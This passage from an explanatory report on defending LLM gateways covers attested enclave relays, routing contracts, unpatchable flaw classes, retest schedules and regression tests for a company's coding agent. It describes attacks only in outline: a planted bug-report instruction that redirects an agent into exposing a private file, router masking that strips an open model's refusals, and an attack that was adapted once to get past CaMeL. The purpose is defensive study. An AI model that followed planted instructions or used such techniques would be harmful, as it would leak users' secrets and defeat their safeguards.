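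1. **Publish.** The operator releases the source code of the relay, the part of the gateway that handles readable traffic. It also publishes the build instructions and the resulting measurement, signs them, and records them in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
2. **Audit and pin.** The customer reviews the code, rebuilds it and checks that the measurement matches. The customer's software then accepts only that measurement.
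3. **Attest.** At the start of each session, a small program on the laptop sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns a signed statement containing that number, its measurement and a hash of the certificate for the current connection.
4. **Verify.** The laptop program checks all three. If any is wrong, it sends nothing.
5. **Choose a destination.** The untrusted part of the gateway selects a provider account by name. The enclave looks up the address in a list inside its own measured program, so the operator can't substitute another.
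6. **Relay.** The enclave replaces the customer's gateway credential with the provider's key and forwards the request body unchanged. It returns the response byte for byte and tells the operator only the token counts, the status and the delay.

The closest existing design checks the enclave after the response arrives, by which time a dishonest gateway would already have the prompt. Coding agents may also act on the first part of a streamed reply, so a check at the end can come too late. AEGIS protects each piece as it arrives.

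The relay has 851 lines of code. A broader count gives 1,236 lines for AEGIS and 10,434 for the closest open gateway. To test whether such a small program is easy to audit, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. That is encouraging, but the researchers chose the faults, and an operator trying to hide a fault would choose it more carefully.

For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for about 2. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The added delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one. These delays are minor compared with a model call, which takes about a second.

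AEGIS still depends on several things:

- The provider has to be honest, because it receives the readable request.
- The enclave hardware has to resist attack, and researchers have broken enclaves before.
- The audit has to catch any malicious code that the operator published.
- The public authorities that issue web certificates must not issue a false one for the provider.

The operator can also see the size and timing of each encrypted piece. Researchers have previously reconstructed text from those alone, and a gateway operator is unusually well placed to try. Padding the pieces would help, but the prototype doesn't pad them.

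For the coding assistant, AEGIS would deal with the gateway's part in both top-ranked assumptions. It wouldn't have prevented the thefts in the Dragos experiment where attackers had broken into model hosts, because a gateway working correctly would still have delivered the secrets to those hosts intact. The company can't install AEGIS on a rented gateway, so the vendor would have to adopt it.

### Putting the route in a contract

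AEGIS lets the operator choose among approved providers. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) moves that choice into the enclave, where it must follow a contract that the customer sends with the request.

The contract lists the routes on which a request may start, the failures that permit a switch to another route, the maximum number of attempts and the agreed prices. Suppose it requires requests to start with provider A and allows provider B only if A times out. The customer's software then accepts a result from B after a timeout at A but rejects one if the request went to B first, whereas a simple list of approved providers would allow both.

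At the end, the enclave signs a record of the attempts, the token counts and the charge. The customer can recalculate the charge but has to trust the provider's token count. Routes and prices arrive as separate signed documents, so the operator can update them without rebuilding the enclave's program.

In controlled tests, the system added 0.44 milliseconds at the 95th percentile when handling one request at a time. A prototype on Amazon's enclaves completed 30 live requests, but each had only one permitted route, so the test didn't cover fallbacks. The record ends at the provider's address, so it wouldn't have exposed Novita's mistake, because Novita forwarded the requests it received to another company.

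| Design | Who has to adopt it | What the customer can check | What the customer still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c (Luo and colleagues) | Provider | The command is the one the provider signed | The provider, and the path by which its key arrived |
| AEX (Guan) | Provider or another signer | The response belongs to the request, with any declared changes | Every signer in the chain |
| AEGIS (Xie and colleagues) | Gateway operator | The audited relay is handling the traffic | The hardware, the audit, the certificate authorities and the provider |
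| Routing contract (Wang and Tian) | Gateway operator | The route and the charge followed the contract | The hardware, the enclave's program and the provider |

A company that can choose only one of the four should probably ask its vendor for an attested gateway, because signatures don't address copied secrets. None of the four stops a stranger's bug report from misleading an agent, because the resulting command really does come from the model.

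### Flaws that nobody can patch

For AI weaknesses with no known fix, Sinha and colleagues look to the few similar cases in ordinary security, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. In those cases, engineers patch the known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other layers of protection.

Sinha and colleagues advise testers to record an unpatchable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate flaw within it. Public catalogues already list types of weakness separately from individual vulnerabilities. In the company's records, "text from outsiders can redirect an agent" would be a class, and the bug report that exposes a private file would be one flaw in it. The company can close that flaw after restricting the reader agent to fixed labels, but the class stays open, and every new agent needs a test for it.

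Open-weight models need particular care because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Sinha and colleagues suggest that disclosure for these models may need more time and involve more parties. A developer who learns that masking a few routers removes a model's refusals can train the next version differently, but the current version will keep the weakness for as long as people run it.

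### When to test again

A result describes the system on the day of the test. The company can't rerun every test after each change, so it needs to know which changes affect which assumptions.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, or new serving software at the host | Refusal rates on every route, planted instructions, and the comparison with the official model |
| New host in the gateway's pool | Canaries and returned commands through that host |
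| New threshold or new model router | Reworded requests, cost, and the share of harmful requests that each model receives |
| New tool, new permission or changed tool description | The tool's effects in a sandbox, and every sender and receiver in the agent matrix that can now reach it |
| New version of an attested relay | The code audit, the rebuild and the measurement |
| No known change for a month | Canaries, returned commands and the model comparison |

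The last row is necessary because a vendor can change its service without telling anyone. In Wu and colleagues' second round, one service that had matched the official model no longer did.

A good design can reduce this work. In AEGIS, changes to billing, scheduling and account management happen outside the enclave, so they don't alter the measurement. Adding a destination does alter it, because the list of addresses is part of the measured program. With Wang and Tian's contracts, a new route needs no new measurement, but the customer has to authorize it before the enclave can use it.

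### Turning a finding into a regression test

A regression test checks that an old fault hasn't returned. The company can build one from the bug-report finding by saving the planted instruction, the canary, the permissions and the failure condition. The test fails if the canary appears on the public bug tracker.

The tester should first run the test on the unrepaired system, where it should fail. Xie and colleagues did this by confirming that each attack worked on an ordinary gateway before trying it on AEGIS. They also guarded against tests that pass for the wrong reason. One of their checks captures network traffic and searches it for readable text. It treats an empty capture as a failure, because otherwise the check would pass without having examined any data.

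The number of retest runs depends on what a pass should show. If the attack worked 18% of the time before the repair and still does, 16 runs have a 95% chance of catching it. The true rate could be as low as 10%, which would take 29 runs. But a repair that still failed 1% of the time would pass all 29 about three times in four, and ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 runs.

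Repairs based on signatures are easier to retest because the correct result is certain. On a test gateway, the tester alters one harmless command and removes the signature from another command. The repair fails if the laptop accepts either command even once.

A retest should add new versions of the saved attack, because a repair may block only the original wording. The people who made the repair shouldn't have seen these versions, and at least one should come from somebody who knows how the repair works. Luo and colleagues tried this with CaMeL, a design that commits an agent to a plan before it reads outside data. CaMeL had cut the success rate of their gateway attack to about 15%, but the rate rose to 50% after they adapted the attack once. CaMeL was built to defend against planted text, not dishonest gateways, so this isn't a failure of its original purpose. But a company that retested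 with only the first version of the attack would have greatly overestimated how well the repair worked.
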